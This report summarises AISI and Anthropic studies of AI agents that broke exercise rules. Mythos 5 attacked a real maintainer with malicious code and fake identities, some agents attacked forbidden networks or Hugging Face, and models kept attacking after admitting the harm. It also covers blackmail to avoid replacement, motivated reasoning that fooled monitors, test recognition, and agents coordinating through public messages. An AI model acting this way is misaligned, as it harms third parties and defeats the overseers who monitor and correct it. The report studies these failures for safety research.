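AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Nine of those runs were from Mythos 5, out of its 43 (21%), and one was from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35 (3%). Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, not separate incidents.

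An error in the exercise partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly banned agents from the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with this error. An impossible task may push an agent towards breaking the rules, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they could have solved the task as intended.

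Like Mythos 5, OpenAI agents attacked a real target that summer. During a security test in July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

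### Telling the agent that its target is real

During the July run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In four other incidents that Anthropic has disclosed, Claude had more reason to believe it was in an exercise. It had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Mythos 5 had no such instruction in AISI's test. If it had only misunderstood its situation, correcting the facts should have stopped the attack.

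Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested this by replaying the run (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced the earlier history with a summary, as scaffolds do on long jobs, and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. Next, they either let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of Mythos 5's actions, so the replay couldn't affect anyone.

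Once Mythos 5 had about four clarifications, it usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But the clarifications had no visible effect on whether it continued the attack. With all 16, it continued in all 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues count preparing a further attack as continuing.

Five other models also frequently continued while answering that a real person would be harmed: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the mismatch between answers and actions depends on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

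Adding a direct prohibition worked much better than giving the facts alone. When the researchers also added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs. Operators should therefore state limits explicitly and not assume that an agent will infer them from the harm it could do. But three runs in 25 is still far too many when the target is a stranger, and Mythos 5 also ignored limits in its original instructions when it attacked the forbidden network.

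One weakness of the replay is that the clarifications appeared in notes that Mythos 5 would normally have written itself, and they clashed with what it had been doing. The model might give more weight to the same facts in a message from its operator. Still, the result suggests that asking an agent what it would do is not a reliable way to vet it. An agent planning an event might correctly answer that inventing a rival's quote would cheat the caterer, and then invent one in its next email.

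### Bad reasons and momentum

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why models answered that the maintainer was fictional, and collected 15 types of invalid argument. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although it really was 2026. Some arguments were circular: the exercise must have a solution, the only remaining solution involves the maintainer, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

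All of these arguments favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue, and the researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish a task. A lack of ability doesn't explain it, because Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models. The training explanation is less certain, since AISI had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

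Motivated reasoning also can't explain every attack, because models often attacked without explicitly reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning appeared in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

Anthropic's researchers suggest "momentum" instead. In a passage Deutscher quotes, they propose that the summary and the agent's previous actions make its current course seem already approved by somebody. This resembles the self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, where models made more mistakes after seeing earlier ones in their history. XenoSpectrum describes a matching pattern in the incident analyses, where recognising the harm early made an attack less likely, but attacks that had begun almost never stopped.

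Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an agent the same facts and the same blocked routes, but with no attack under way. The agent should attack much less often if momentum is the main cause, and almost as often if it reasons its way towards whatever finishes the task. UK AISI uses a similar comparison to test whether models sabotage safety research. In one version the model starts without prompting, and in the other its earlier reasoning and actions are the beginning of a sabotage attempt.

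### Newer models attack less, for reasons in dispute

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July attack was a fluke. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and examined the reasons it gave when it didn't.

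| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
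| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons for some of the low rates make them less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, such as trouble creating an account. A more capable model with the same attitude might have succeeded. Opus 4.8's 8% rate may also be too low, because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

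Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet, but the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

Earlier safety tests gave little warning of the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's general alignment assessment of Mythos 5 rated the two as roughly comparable, though it did mention that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

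Anthropic's later models almost never delivered an attack. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later Claude models raised it much more often. The published results fit both explanations. Testers could help tell the two apart by comparing attack rates in exercises that the newer models don't recognise as alignment tests, if they can build enough such exercises.

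False reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring system would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's written reasoning made the attack look legitimate. A monitor that relies on an agent's description of its target will repeat the agent's mistake. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

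### How far ahead were these agents looking?

Most of this behavior required little foresight. The blackmailing models faced replacement within hours and needed to send only one threatening email. MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Shambaugh after its code was rejected, and the post did not obviously help get the code accepted. Both look more like improvised responses to an obstacle than parts of a long plan.

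Mythos 5 planned further ahead. It had to create an identity, win the maintainer's approval, wait for the target machine to download the code, and then use that access to find the data. The fake accounts were useful only for those later steps. In its reasoning during one of AISI's simulated exercises, it described a similar plan as "dead UNLESS a release appears organically", so it was taking into account a future event outside its control.

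This was planned influence over a person, but for a goal that ended with the run. Mythos 5 turned to the maintainer only after permitted methods had failed. It didn't befriend anyone before it needed something, or give up progress on the exercise to gain influence for later use. The theoretical argument about power concerns agents with lasting aims, which might do both.

In the July incident, an agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The agent's purpose is unclear. It may have been trying to help future runs, but AISI was testing several agents at the same time, so it may only have been seeking help with its own task.

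AISI's replay method could help distinguish a plan from an improvised reaction. Suppose researchers create two versions of a run that differ only in when the target machine next downloads software, which is after 20 turns in one and long after the run ends in the other. An agent that is planning for the download should pursue the maintainer in the first version and give up in the second. An agent that merely keeps doing what it was already doing, or attacks whatever blocks its way, would keep pursuing the maintainer in both.

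Researchers could look for aims beyond the assigned task by giving the agent a chance to win a maintainer's trust when that trust would be useful only in later, unrelated jobs. If the agent repeatedly used turns on this to the detriment of its current task, that would be much stronger evidence of a long planning horizon than anything in the July run. Researchers could use the agent's written reasoning to decide where to look, but Mythos 5 made bad arguments about the maintainer, so they should also check whether the agent's behaviour changes when they change when the trust would be useful.
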